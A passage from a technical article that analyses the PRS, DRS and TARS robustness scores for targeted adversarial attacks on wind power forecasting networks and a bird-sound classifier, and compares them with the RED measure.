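$$\mathrm{TARS}_\beta=(1+\beta^2)\,\frac{\mathrm{PRS}\cdot\mathrm{DRS}}{\beta^2\cdot\mathrm{PRS}+\mathrm{DRS}}$$

With β = 1 this is the harmonic mean of the PRS and the DRS, which is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. The table shows it for the three attacks on the trader's forecast, with the arithmetic mean for comparison.

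| Attack | Distance to target | PRS | DRS | TARS (β = 1) | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (46, 54) | 8 → 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| B: (70, 30) | 8 → 24 | 0.018 | 1.00 | 0.036 | 0.51 |
| C: (50, 50) | 8 → 4 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attack A gave the trader exactly what he wanted, and Attack B multiplied the forecast error by five. An arithmetic mean would put the model near the middle of the scale in both cases, because a perfect score on one measure would offset a very low score on the other. The harmonic mean is low if either score is low, because the low score's large reciprocal dominates the average. For Attack B, the reciprocals are 54.6 and 1, their average is 27.8, and the total is 1/27.8, or 0.036. With β = 1, the total can never be more than twice the lower score.

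If both scores are zero, the formula gives 0/0, and the tester has to set the total to 0 by hand. This can happen in practice because a computer rounds a small enough exponential to exactly zero.

Attack C is harder to judge. It made the forecast perfect, yet the total fell to 0.54, because the PRS is capped and so an improvement in accuracy cannot offset the movement toward the target. If the true output had been (46, 54), the trader's own target, Attack A would have removed the whole error of the clean forecast and still received a TARS of 0. That score is absurd as a measure of damage on that day and makes sense only as a measure of control, because an outsider could set the forecast to a value of his choice, and the true output may be different next time.

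### What β means

TARS takes its form from the F-score, a measure from information retrieval. There the two ingredients are precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant documents that the search retrieved. *Reformulating van Rijsbergen's $F_{\beta}$ metric for weighted binary cross-entropy* (2022) traces the F-score to an effectiveness measure by the computer scientist C. J. van Rijsbergen, in which a weight α = 1/(β² + 1) applies to precision. In TARS the PRS takes the place of precision and the DRS that of recall. Written with reciprocals, the formula becomes

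$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{TARS}_\beta}=\frac{1}{1+\beta^2}\cdot\frac{1}{\mathrm{PRS}}+\frac{\beta^2}{1+\beta^2}\cdot\frac{1}{\mathrm{DRS}}$$

With β = 2, TARS gives the reciprocal of the DRS a weight of 0.8 and that of the PRS a weight of 0.2, a ratio of four to one. Heinrich and colleagues describe β as making the DRS β times as important as the PRS, but this does not refer to the ratio of the weights. The phrase goes back to van Rijsbergen, who defined β as the ratio of recall to precision at which a small gain in either raises the total equally. For TARS with β = 2, this happens when the DRS is twice the PRS, for example at 0.8 and 0.4. If the two scores are equal, a small gain in the DRS raises the total four times as much as the same gain in the PRS.

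For the trader's forecast, β changes the totals but does little to rescue a very low score:

| Attack | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.023 | 0.036 | 0.085 |
| C | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

The model would look more robust against Attack B than against Attack C only if β were above about 5.6. *Combining Evaluation Metrics via the Unanimous Improvement Ratio* (2014) describes the same property of the F-score, which is low at any weighting for a system with very low precision or recall.

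That stability disappears when neither score is very low. The same work warns that the F-score can be overly sensitive to small changes in the weight, and TARS has the same problem. Suppose one model has a PRS of 0.80 and a DRS of 0.40, and another has 0.45 and 0.70. With β = 1, their totals are 0.53 and 0.55, so the second model ranks higher. With β = 0.9, they are 0.55 and 0.54, so the first does. Few testers could justify choosing β = 1 over β = 0.9, so a ranking this close has no practical meaning.

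### Is the harmonic mean the right choice?

Heinrich and colleagues require the total to be high only when both scores are high. They justify the harmonic mean by comparing it with the arithmetic mean, and they are clearly right to prefer it. But using the lower of the two scores as the total would also meet the requirement. It would give 0.00, 0.02 and 0.37 for the three attacks, without any β.

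The harmonic mean is easier to justify in information retrieval than in the TARS. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, notes that it is commonly appropriate for averaging rates or frequencies. Precision and recall are both shares with the same numerator, the number of relevant documents found. Their harmonic mean, the F-score, is therefore also a share: twice that number, divided by the number of retrieved documents plus the number of relevant ones. The PRS and the DRS are exponentials of ratios and are not based on a common count, so a TARS of 0.54 cannot be read as a share. Even in information retrieval, Powers considers the F-score unsuitable for most uses.

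Another objection is that the mean combines two very different quantities. Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2021), in *F∗: an interpretable transformation of the F-measure*, report that some researchers question whether one number should combine two qualities as distinct as precision and recall. Error and movement toward a target are at least as distinct. With β = 1, TARS scores a doubled error (a PRS of 0.37) and a halved distance to the target (a DRS of 0.37) as equally bad. Which is worse depends on the application and can't be determined from the formulas. A doubled error may be much worse for a grid operator who pays for every megawatt of imbalance, while a halved distance may be much worse for an electricity exchange worried about manipulation.

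### Where the formulas mislead

Some flaws in these scores follow directly from the fractions they use. If the clean prediction already lies inside the band, the numerator of the band DRS is 0. The exponential is then exp(1) = 2.72, which the cap reduces to 1, so the DRS is 1 whatever the attack does. Take the band from 40 to 48 again, with a true output of (47, 45) and a clean prediction of (46, 44). An attack that pushes the forecast down to (40, 40) produces the largest error possible within the band, yet the DRS is 1.00, which is supposed to mean that the attack failed. The TARS is still low, about 0.01, but only because the error rose from 1 to 6.08 and brought the PRS down to 0.006.

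The flaw also distorts averages. If 60% of the forecasts in a test set start inside the band, the mean DRS cannot fall below 0.60, even if the attack moves every other forecast into the band. Heinrich and colleagues' CNN had a mean DRS of 0.59 for the band from 0 to 0.25 of capacity but at most 0.18 for the three higher bands. This distortion may be one reason for the difference, since forecasts for calm days would already lie in the lowest band. A tester can avoid the distortion by reporting how many forecasts start inside the band and averaging the DRS over the rest.

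A target close to the clean prediction causes a related problem, because the DRS measures distance to the target relative to the starting distance. If the clean forecast is 0.2 megawatts from the target and the attack moves it an unnoticeable 0.1 megawatts closer, the DRS is 0.37. If the target is 40 megawatts away and the attack moves the forecast 10 megawatts closer, the DRS is 0.72. The model therefore scores as more robust in the second case, even though the attack moved the forecast a hundred times as far.

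The PRS is likewise oversensitive when the clean error is tiny, and the harmonic mean passes this on to the TARS. Suppose the truth is (50, 50), the clean prediction is (50.1, 49.9), and an attack aimed at (46, 54) moves the forecast only to (50.5, 49.5). The forecast has moved slightly away from the target, so the DRS is 1, but the error has grown fivefold, so the PRS is 0.018. The TARS is 0.036, the same as for Attack B, which left the forecast off by 20 megawatts. An arithmetic mean would have fallen only to 0.51.

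The constant γ is far too small to prevent this. A tester could replace it in the PRS with a negligible error, such as 1 megawatt. The harmless change would then have a PRS of 1 and Attack B a PRS of 0.05. But scores would be comparable only between testers who chose the same value.

Adding the DRS doesn't stop a useless model from looking robust either. If a model always returns the same number, its output also stays the same distance from any target, so its TARS is a perfect 1. *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (2020) scores classifiers by the ratio of attacked to clean accuracy, which has the same weakness. It therefore compares the ratios of two networks only after checking that their clean accuracies are comparable, a precaution that also works for TARS.

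Finally, the scores measure movement only relative to the truth and the tester's chosen target. Suppose the target for the original forecast is (60, 60) and the attack produces (46, 54), as in Attack A. The error is still 4, and the distance to (60, 60) is 10.8 both before and after the attack, so the DRS is 1 and the TARS is a perfect 1.00. Yet the forecast has changed from falling to rising, and a trader who wanted that change would consider the attack a complete success.

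A measure of instability would have revealed this, and some composite scores for classifiers include one. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a tool that tests classifiers on tabular data such as network traffic records. Its robustness score combines three quantities: how often an attack produces the class the attacker chose, how often it changes the predicted class to any other, and how much accuracy the model loses. The first and third correspond roughly to the DRS and the PRS, but TARS has no counterpart to the second.

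AURORA also accounts for how plausible the altered inputs are. An attack on tabular data can produce impossible records, such as one that belongs to two mutually exclusive categories. AURORA computes a distance between the original and altered inputs, adds a penalty for such violations if that distance already exceeds a threshold, and reduces the attack's contribution to the score accordingly. An attack at one and a half times the threshold distance counts for 55% of its full value, and one at twice the threshold counts for 10%. TARS controls plausibility only through the perturbation budget, so an attack that stays within the budget counts fully, no matter how unrealistic the resulting weather map looks.

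### What a single total hides

With β = 1, swapping the PRS and the DRS leaves the TARS unchanged. A TARS of 0.04 could therefore come from an attack that made the forecast much less accurate but missed its target, or from one that came close to its target without reducing accuracy. The two cases call for different responses, because a grid operator might catch the first by checking whether the forecast is plausible, whereas a forecast that is no less accurate than usual would pass most such checks.

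The total can mislead, as a later application shows. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2025) adapted the scores to AudioProtoPNet, a neural network that identifies birds by comparing a recording with prototypes, which are learned examples of each species' sounds. The attacks were meant to make the network's internal representation of a recording resemble a randomly selected prototype. The DRS measured how close any part of that representation came to the prototype, using the angle between them as the distance. For the PRS, the paper replaced RMSE with a measure of classification quality for which higher is better, so the clean value moved to the top of the fraction. It set β to 1.

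Under the largest attack budget tested, the ordinarily trained network had a PRS of 0.07, a DRS of 0.71 and a TARS of 0.12. Its ability to identify birds had collapsed, but the attacks had moved the representation only moderately closer to the chosen prototype. Someone who saw only the TARS might mistakenly conclude that attackers could move the representation almost anywhere they chose.

Adversarial training raised the PRS to 0.43, the DRS to 0.92 and the TARS to 0.57. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues read a high TARS as a sign that the network's prototype-based explanations are stable. The higher DRS does support an improvement in stability, but it contributed very little to the rise in the TARS, which came mostly from better classification under attack, as measured by the PRS. The TARS would be about 0.13 if only the DRS had risen, and about 0.54 if only the PRS had risen.

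For the wind forecasts, Heinrich and colleagues computed all three scores for each test sample and then averaged each score separately, so the mean TARS is not the harmonic mean of the mean PRS and the mean DRS. If a test set consisted only of Attack A and Attack B, the mean PRS would be 0.51 and the mean DRS 0.50. Their harmonic mean is 0.50, which suggests a moderately robust model, but the mean TARS is 0.018 because each attack did severe harm of one kind. For the CNN and the lowest band, the mean PRS was 0.12 and the mean DRS was 0.59. Their harmonic mean is 0.20, but the reported TARS was 0.10. The mean TARS is the better summary because it reflects that nearly every forecast failed in one way or the other. Because the harmonic mean is concave, the mean TARS can never be higher than the harmonic mean of the two mean scores. A large gap between them means that the two kinds of harm often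 affected different forecasts.

### Choosing the targets first

Heinrich and colleagues advise developers to carry out a threat analysis before the test, to identify the important attack scenarios and the attacker's targets and constraints in each. Developers should then calculate the TARS separately for every relevant target and constraint, to see where the model is most vulnerable. Heinrich and colleagues did this with four targets (rising, falling, constant and zigzag wind power) and four bands, each a quarter of capacity wide. They included the zigzag, which would serve no realistic purpose for an attacker, to test how arbitrarily an attack could shape the forecast.

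Separate totals matter because an attacker can choose his goal. If a model has a TARS of 0.90 for three targets and 0.10 for a fourth, the average of 0.70 hides the fact that an attacker who wants the fourth target will very likely get it. Averages over attack methods have the same weakness. For example, *TASER* (2026) describes a training method that raised an image classifier's mean accuracy under two attacks by 6.32 percentage points in one set of experiments. But an attacker who can run both attacks will use whichever works better. Alongside its average, AURORA reports a worst case based on the most effective method for each attack objective.

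A threat analysis also addresses the problem of the unnamed target, but only for threats that somebody thought of. If the developer of the trader's forecast had listed "make the wind appear to rise" as a threat, (46, 54) would have been among the targets and Attack A would have scored 0. Heinrich and colleagues chose their targets by hand and would like to see methods that generate realistic ones automatically. Zhang and colleagues' method, which derives targets from the clean prediction, is a step toward this. It also reduces the risk that a target happens to lie close to the clean forecast, if the distortion is large enough.

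The advice helps less with the other flaws. A band fixed in advance will still contain some clean forecasts, and their DRS will still be 1. A very accurate clean forecast will still have a PRS near 0 after a trivial change, whatever the attacker's target. Choosing sensible targets also doesn't show whether a low TARS comes from accuracy loss or from movement toward the target. To show this, the tester has to report the PRS and the DRS next to each TARS, as Heinrich and colleagues do, along with the clean and attacked errors in the unit of the forecast.

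A threat analysis can help with the choice of β because it identifies who an attack would harm and how. Christen, Hand and Kirielle argue more generally in *A Review of the F-Measure* that different measures can lead to very different choices, so the measure should match the objectives. A grid operator and an electricity exchange might reasonably want different values of β for the same forecast. Each can compute its own totals if the tester publishes the PRS and DRS for each sample, but not from the averages.

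## What have these scores revealed in experiments?

Heinrich and colleagues first tested the PRS, DRS and TARS in the wind power study that introduced them. They attacked two forecasting networks with the same method and budget. The attacks hardly changed the forecasts of the LSTM, which covers single wind farms, but they could make the CNN, which covers all of Germany, output almost any pattern the attacker chose.

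### Two networks under the same attacks

The LSTM data come from ten wind farms in Australia and cover 2012 and 2013. Heinrich and colleagues used a separate LSTM for each farm and tested it on the second half of 2013. Each LSTM's inputs are the farm's measured power for the past 12 hours and one forecast wind speed for each of the next eight hours.

The CNN uses weather maps of Germany on a grid of 100 by 85 cells, each 10 kilometres wide. To forecast a single hour, it uses the maps for that hour and the four hours before it, a total of 42,500 wind speeds. The German data run from January 2019 to June 2021. Heinrich and colleagues divided them into eight subsets, each with its own CNN and three-month test period.

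The attacks could change only the wind speeds, within the budget of about 0.5 metres per second (ε = 0.15) and in 100 PGD steps. Every test forecast faced one untargeted attack, one attack for each of the four targets and one for each of the four bands. As a baseline, Heinrich and colleagues also drew random noise 100 times within the same budget and kept the draw that did the most damage. The untargeted attacks gave these results, with RMSE as a percentage of installed capacity:

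| Network and training | Clean RMSE | RMSE under noise | RMSE under PGD | PRS under noise | PRS under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, ordinary | 12.90 | 13.01 | 15.30 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| LSTM, adversarial | 13.24 | 13.29 | 14.99 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| CNN, ordinary | 5.24 | 5.22 | 46.18 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| CNN, adversarial | 6.22 | 6.21 | 7.77 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

With ordinary training, the CNN was much more accurate than the other network, but only without an attack. PGD must have shifted the CNN's forecasts by at least 41 percentage points on average, because a forecast's error cannot grow by more than the forecast changes. That shift is about four times what would be expected from a real turbine's power curve. Random noise within the same limit on input changes had almost no effect, so the damage came from how PGD arranged its changes.

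The PRS values in the table differ from what the RMSEs beside them would give, because each is an average of the scores of single forecasts. The CNN's average error grew 8.8-fold, which would give a PRS of 0.0004, but the reported value is 0.05. For the LSTM, the average errors would give 0.83, but the reported value is 0.79. A few forecasts that resist the attack keep the mean PRS well above zero, however badly the others do. Forecasts that were almost exact before the attack pull the mean down, because the PRS is oversensitive for them.

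The CNN's PRS under noise was 0.93, even though its mean RMSE was slightly lower than without noise. The PRS can fall when the mean error doesn't rise, because each forecast's score is capped at 1 before averaging, which leaves out every improvement. For example, if all the clean errors were equal and noise raised half of them by 15% and lowered the other half by 15%, the mean error would not change, but the mean PRS would be 0.93.

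### The LSTM: small movements

For the ordinarily trained LSTM, the TARS ranged from 0.78 to 0.84 for the four bands and from 0.86 to 0.90 for the four targets. The DRS for the targets was about 0.9, which means the attacks closed roughly a tenth of the distance to their targets.

Heinrich and colleagues also raised the attack budget for one example forecast. The forecast did not closely match the target until ε reached 3.0 (about 10 metres per second), 20 times the normal budget. By then the altered wind speeds often had the same shape as the forecast, so to get a forecast of rising power, the attacker had to supply rising wind. From this, Heinrich and colleagues hypothesise that the network behaves in a physically correct way even under attack. The three scores could not have revealed this behaviour because they use only the network's outputs.

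### The CNN: where the two scores disagree

The CNN's results for each goal were as follows.

| Attacker's goal | PRS, ordinary | DRS, ordinary | TARS, ordinary | PRS, adversarial | DRS, adversarial | TARS, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Falling | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Constant | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
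| Zigzag | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Band 0–0.25 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Band 0.25–0.5 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Band 0.5–0.75 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Band 0.75–1 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.66 |

With ordinary training, the zigzag target has the highest PRS of the four targets and the lowest DRS. A tester who looked only at accuracy would call the zigzag attack the least harmful, although it came closest to its target. This attack is also the clearest evidence of how much control an attacker has, because it produced a sawtooth pattern in a national wind forecast.

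When an attack nearly reaches its target, the error of the attacked prediction is roughly the distance between the target and the real output. The PRS then depends on the clean error and on where the tester placed the target, and hardly at all on how well the network resists the attack. The PRS was high here probably because the zigzag target lay closer to the real output than the other targets did. The TARS is correctly 0.00 because the DRS pulls it down.

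These averages reflect most of the forecasts, not just a few bad cases. For each of the four targets, at least three quarters of the forecasts had a TARS below 0.00000045. A harmonic mean is never lower than the lower of its two parts, so at least one of the two scores was also below that value. According to the formulas, each of those attacks either closed more than 93% of the distance to the target or multiplied the error by more than 15.

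After adversarial training, the two scores disagree in the opposite direction. The rising target now has the highest DRS of the four, 0.90, and the lowest PRS, 0.65, so the attack that moved the forecasts least toward its target harmed accuracy most. This can happen because the PRS depends on the relative change in the forecast's error, while the DRS depends on the relative change in its distance from the target. Suppose the real output for one hour is 20% of capacity, the clean forecast is 26% and the target is 80%. An attack raises the forecast to 29%. The error grows from 6 points to 9, which gives a PRS of 0.61, while the distance to the target shrinks only from 54 points to 51, which gives a DRS of 0.94. When the network is accurate and the target is distant, a small shift toward the target will usually lower the PRS much more than the DRS.

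The bands show the same effect. For the adversarially trained CNN, the three upper bands have almost the same PRS (0.64, 0.62 and 0.61), so the attacks damaged accuracy about equally, but the DRS climbs from 0.54 to 0.78 to 0.89. Wind output is usually well below capacity, so a typical forecast is much closer to the band from 0.25 to 0.5 than to the band from 0.75 to 1. If the attack lifts the forecast by a similar amount each time, it covers a larger share of the distance to the nearer band. The LSTM's DRS rises in the same order over these bands, and its PRS is again almost constant. Both networks were found to be most vulnerable to the band from 0.25 to 0.5, but this may be more because forecasts usually lie near that band than because the networks have any special weakness there.

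### What adversarial training bought

Training against untargeted attacks also protected the CNN against the other two kinds. Its TARS rose from at most 0.10 to at least 0.46 against attacks aimed at the bands, and from at most 0.01 to at least 0.69 against attacks aimed at the targets. In the targeted tests, at least three quarters of its forecasts had a TARS above 0.55. With equal weights, a TARS that high requires both scores to be above about 0.38, so the attacks on these forecasts less than doubled the error and closed less than half of the distance to the target. Attacks still succeeded against some individual forecasts.

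Adversarial training raised the CNN's clean RMSE from 5.24% to 6.22%, which is almost a fifth more error when there is no attack. The PRS doesn't include this increase. Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen, and the RMSEs allow a rough estimate of how often that must be. Averaged over clean and attacked forecasts, the adversarially trained CNN has the lower error if an untargeted attacker alters more than about 2.5% of them. For the LSTM, adversarial training lowers the RMSE by only 0.31 percentage points under attack and raises it by 0.34 points otherwise, so an attacker would have to alter more than half of the forecasts before it reduced the average error. Yet the LSTM's PRS, DRS and TARS all improved, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have adopted adversarial training.

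### A total below both of its parts

In several rows of the CNN's table, the TARS is lower than both the PRS and the DRS. For the band from 0.25 to 0.5 after adversarial training, for example, the TARS is 0.46, while the other two scores are 0.64 and 0.54. This is again because the reported TARS is the average of each forecast's harmonic mean, not the harmonic mean of the average PRS and DRS. Many forecasts did well on one score and badly on the other, which lowers that average.

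The F-score, on which the TARS is modelled, has the same ambiguity. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that researchers use two different formulas for macro F1 when they test a classifier with several classes. Some compute an F-score for each class and average the results, while others average precision and recall over the classes, then combine the two averages. The formulas rarely agree, and their results can differ by as much as 0.5. The second gives higher scores to classifiers with lopsided errors.

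The two ways of averaging a TARS give similar results when forecasts behave alike. For the LSTM and the rising target, the reported TARS is 0.89, and so, approximately, is the harmonic mean of the averages. Readers can't compare TARS values across studies unless each study states the order of averaging.

### Is the number of inputs to blame?

Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the CNN is so vulnerable because its input is large. An earlier study of classifiers supports this idea, and a linear model shows how input size could matter. If n inputs have equal weights and the attacker changes each by ε in the direction that serves the attack, all the effects add up. If each changes by ε in a random direction, most of the effects cancel. The deliberate attack therefore typically moves the output about √n times as far as the random change, where √n is about 3 for the LSTM's 8 wind speeds and about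 206 for the CNN's 42,500. Consistent with this, the CNN in the experiment barely reacted to noise but collapsed under PGD, and the perturbation in Heinrich and colleagues' example raised the wind in some places and lowered it in others.

The comparison cannot show whether input size explains the result, because the two networks differ in other ways. The LSTM also reads 12 hours of measured power that the attacker could not change, which may stabilize its forecast. The architectures differ too, and each LSTM had 16.5 months of training data, while each CNN had only about 5.2. Adversarial training also matters. The adversarially trained CNN reads just as many wind speeds, but its error under attack rose only to 7.77%. A large input may make an attack easier, but how much damage the attacker can do evidently depends on training. Testing one architecture on maps of several resolutions would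 better separate these influences.

If the suspicion is right, forecasting systems in use could be more vulnerable than the CNN, because they often also take maps of air pressure, temperature and humidity as input. Heinrich and colleagues suggest using robust networks to forecast for individual farms and scaling the results up to the region. They leave open whether such forecasts would be as accurate as those made from weather maps.

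### From wind forecasts to bird calls

The three scores require only a measure of quality and a distance to the attacker's goal, so they can be computed for outputs other than forecasts. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) applied them to vectors inside a classifier in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bioacoustics*, a revised version of their bird sound paper. The classifier, AudioProtoPNet, compares recordings with learned prototypes. It turns a five-second clip into a grid of 8 by 19 positions and describes each position with a vector of 1,024 numbers. These vectors are continuous, so an attack on them resembles an attack on a regression model.

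The attacker picks a random prototype as his target, written z̃_adv, and alters the recording so that at least one of the 152 vectors points in the same direction. The distance to the target is

$$D_{min}(z_{adv},\tilde z_{adv})=\min_{h,w}\left\{1-\max\left(0,\;\frac{z_{adv}^{(h,w)}\cdot\tilde z_{adv}}{\lVert z_{adv}^{(h,w)}\rVert_2\,\lVert\tilde z_{adv}\rVert_2}\right)\right\}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the vector at position (h, w) and the prototype. It equals 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, and negative values count as 0. The distance therefore runs from 0 to 1, and it depends only on the best-matching position. The DRS formula is the same, except that D_min replaces the RMSE. If the closest vector has a cosine of 0.30 before the attack and 0.48 after it, the distance falls from 0.70 to 0.52 and the DRS is 0.71.

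For the PRS, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues measure quality with the class mean average precision (cmAP). It shows how well the network ranks clips that contain a species above clips that don't, averaged over all species. With the clean value on top, the formula is

$$\mathrm{PRS}=\min\left(\exp\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{cmAP}(\text{clean})}{\mathrm{cmAP}(\text{attacked})+\eta}\right),\,1\right)$$

Here η is the same tiny constant that the wind study calls γ. Using quality instead of error changes the result considerably. If an attack halves the cmAP from 0.38 to 0.19, this PRS is 0.37. If the error were defined as 1 − cmAP, it would rise from 0.62 to 0.81, and the original formula would give a PRS of 0.74. A classifier's PRS is therefore on a different scale from a forecast's, even though both run from 0 to 1.

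Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues compared ordinary training with two kinds of adversarial training, one using attacks that scramble the model's internal vectors and the other using attacks on its classification. The targeted attacks used ten PGD steps and up to five budgets. The table gives averages over seven test datasets as PRS / DRS / TARS.

| Training | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
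| Ordinary | 0.90 / 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.38 / 0.79 / 0.49 | 0.18 / 0.74 / 0.27 |
| Against attacks on the vectors | 0.86 / 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.39 / 0.85 / 0.50 | 0.26 / 0.82 / 0.37 |
| Against attacks on the classification | 0.87 / 0.97 / 0.91 | 0.57 / 0.94 / 0.69 | 0.52 / 0.94 / 0.65 |

At the smallest of these budgets, all three networks have practically the same TARS, but the ordinarily trained network has the best PRS and the worst DRS. At the larger budgets, the network trained against attacks on the classification does best on both scores, even though the other defence trains directly on attacks against the vectors. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues suggest that regularising the network's decisions directly may be more effective, and they leave the full explanation to future work.

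The differences in TARS between datasets also come mostly from the PRS. With ordinary training and ε = 0.1, the DRS lies between 0.72 and 0.77 on all seven datasets, while the PRS ranges from 0.01 to 0.38 and the TARS from 0.01 to 0.50. The movement toward the prototype was about the same on every dataset, but the loss of classification performance varied. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues infer from the relatively high DRS that the network's vectors do not easily align with an arbitrary prototype. They may be right, but the attack had ten steps, compared with 100 in the wind study, and a longer attack might have moved the vectors closer to the prototype.

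A good TARS also does not mean that a network resists other attacks. The network trained against attacks on the classification had a TARS of 0.65 at ε = 0.1, but its PRS was 0.00 under a direct, untargeted attack on the classification with the same budget. Every other network in the study also had a PRS of 0.00 under that attack.

In the bird study, unlike in the wind study, adversarial training also improved the network's results on unaltered recordings, raising the mean cmAP from 0.38 to as much as 0.42. The networks learned from recordings that focus on a single bird and were tested on continuous recordings full of background noise, and the gains tended to be larger on datasets that differed more from the training data. Because the clean results improved, the higher PRS after training cannot be an artefact of a weaker clean result, as it partly was for the LSTM.

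The TARS values of the two studies are still not comparable. The cmAP can only be calculated for a whole dataset, so the bird study has one PRS per dataset and combines it with the dataset's DRS to get the TARS. Unlike the wind study's TARS, which is calculated for each forecast, the bird study's TARS can't show whether the same recordings suffered both kinds of harm.

### What other studies report instead

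The three scores have not become a standard. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 of attacks on forecasts use other measures. Zhang and colleagues, for example, report a relative change in error. *FABLE* (2025), which attacks weather forecasts in chosen places, compares its method with the wind study's attack, which it lists under the name of that study's software repository. It evaluates that attack with separate errors for the places inside and outside the target area instead of the three scores.

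Some of the alternatives avoid weaknesses of the PRS. *INTARG* (2026) describes an attacker who waits for favourable moments to falsify forecasts of electricity consumption, and it reports the RMSE only for the attacked time steps. An average over all steps would understate the damage at the attacked ones. For example, if an attacker alters 5% of the forecasts and each of those has a PRS of 0.02, the mean PRS over the whole test is still 0.95. *INTARG* also reports how well a detector recognises the altered inputs, which none of the three scores measures.

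*Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) compares targeted and untargeted attacks on electricity price forecasts. It measures how far each attack moves the forecast from the clean prediction, to isolate the effect of the attack from the quality of the model. This distance is a measure of instability, which the TARS does not include. Both attacks caused significant deviations.

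*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) reports clean and attacked MAE and leaves targeted attacks to future work. One of its results is a good reason to report the plain errors. On river flow data, fine-tuning the model against attacks improved both its clean MAE, from 10.62 to 7.35, and its attacked MAE, from 12.06 to 10.10. But the ratio of attacked to clean error rose from 1.14 to 1.37, so a PRS computed from these averages would have dropped from 0.87 to 0.69 and made the better model look less robust.

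## Can targeted and untargeted attacks be put on one scale?

An untargeted attack succeeds by increasing a distance and a targeted attack by reducing one, so a larger distance means a stronger attack in the first case and a weaker one in the second. Heinrich and colleagues therefore wrote two formulas, the PRS and the DRS. Zhang and colleagues wanted one measure for their study of time-series foundation models, which are large forecasting models trained on series from many domains that can forecast a new series without further training.

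### Relative Error Deviation

Their measure, the Relative Error Deviation (RED), divides the change in error by the error before the attack:

$$\mathrm{RED}=\frac{E_{adv}-E_{raw}}{E_{raw}+\gamma}\ \text{ (untargeted)}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{RED}=\frac{E_{raw}-E_{adv}}{E_{raw}+\gamma}\ \text{ (targeted)}$$

Here E_raw and E_adv are the distances of the clean and attacked predictions from a reference sequence, and γ is again a tiny constant. The order of subtraction differs between targeted and untargeted attacks so that a higher RED always means a more effective attack. A RED of 0 means the attack had no effect, and a negative RED means it backfired.

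For the trader's forecast, with the truth as the reference for the untargeted RED and the trader's target for the targeted one, the three attacks give:

| Attack | Untargeted RED | PRS | Targeted RED | DRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (46, 54) | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.00 |
| B: (70, 30) | 4 | 0.02 | −2 | 1.00 |
| C: (50, 50) | −1 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.37 |

RED keeps some information that the caps on the other two scores remove. For example, attack B's targeted RED of −2 shows how far the forecast moved away from the target, which its DRS of 1 does not show.

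Other studies use the untargeted half of RED under different names. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) calls it "degradation" and reports it as a percentage for both mean squared error and mean absolute error.

Both measures compare the series hour by hour. *TSFAdv*, a black-box attack on forecasting models, compares whole trajectories instead. One of its measures is dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses time to align two series before computing their distance. Suppose the true demand is (0, 0, 10, 0), the clean forecast is (0, 0, 8, 0), and an attack changes the forecast to (0, 10, 0, 0), with the right peak in the wrong hour. With MAE, the untargeted RED is 9. With dynamic time warping, it is −1, because the attacked forecast has exactly the right shape. Like the PRS and the DRS, a RED value is hard to interpret without knowing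 the error measure.

The reference sequence matters just as much, and the foundation model study is inconsistent about it. For untargeted attacks, its pseudocode uses the clean forecast as the reference. That forecast is at distance zero from itself, so the formula would divide by γ alone, and any visible change would produce an enormous RED. RED also could not be negative, because no distance is below zero. But the published untargeted values run from −0.01 to 48.79, so Zhang and colleagues seem to have used the clean forecast to build the attacks and the true values to score them. If so, their untargeted RED measures loss of accuracy, as the PRS does. For targeted attacks, the pseudocode uses the attacker's target as the reference.

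### The same ratios in another form

If RED uses the same error measure and reference as the PRS and the DRS, each can be worked out from the other. The relation comes from rearranging the definitions, not from either study, and it ignores γ. In an untargeted attack, the attacked error is 1 + RED times the clean error, and the PRS is the exponential of 1 minus that ratio. In a targeted attack, a share 1 − RED of the distance remains, and the DRS uses the inverse of that share. For attacks that did not backfire,

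$$\mathrm{PRS}=e^{-\mathrm{RED}}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{DRS}=e^{\,1-\frac{1}{1-\mathrm{RED}}}=e^{-\frac{\mathrm{RED}}{1-\mathrm{RED}}}$$

In the toy linear model, the attack that aimed for 0.50 covered 0.07 of the 0.10 it needed, so its RED is 0.7 and its DRS is exp(−0.7/0.3), or about 0.10. The PRS and the DRS both fall as RED rises, so they rank individual attacks of one kind in the same order as RED does, except that all backfires get the same score.

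Targeted and untargeted RED are read in the same direction, but their scales differ because a targeted RED cannot exceed 1, while an untargeted RED has no upper limit.

| What the attack did | RED | PRS or DRS |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the error by half | 0.5 | 0.61 |
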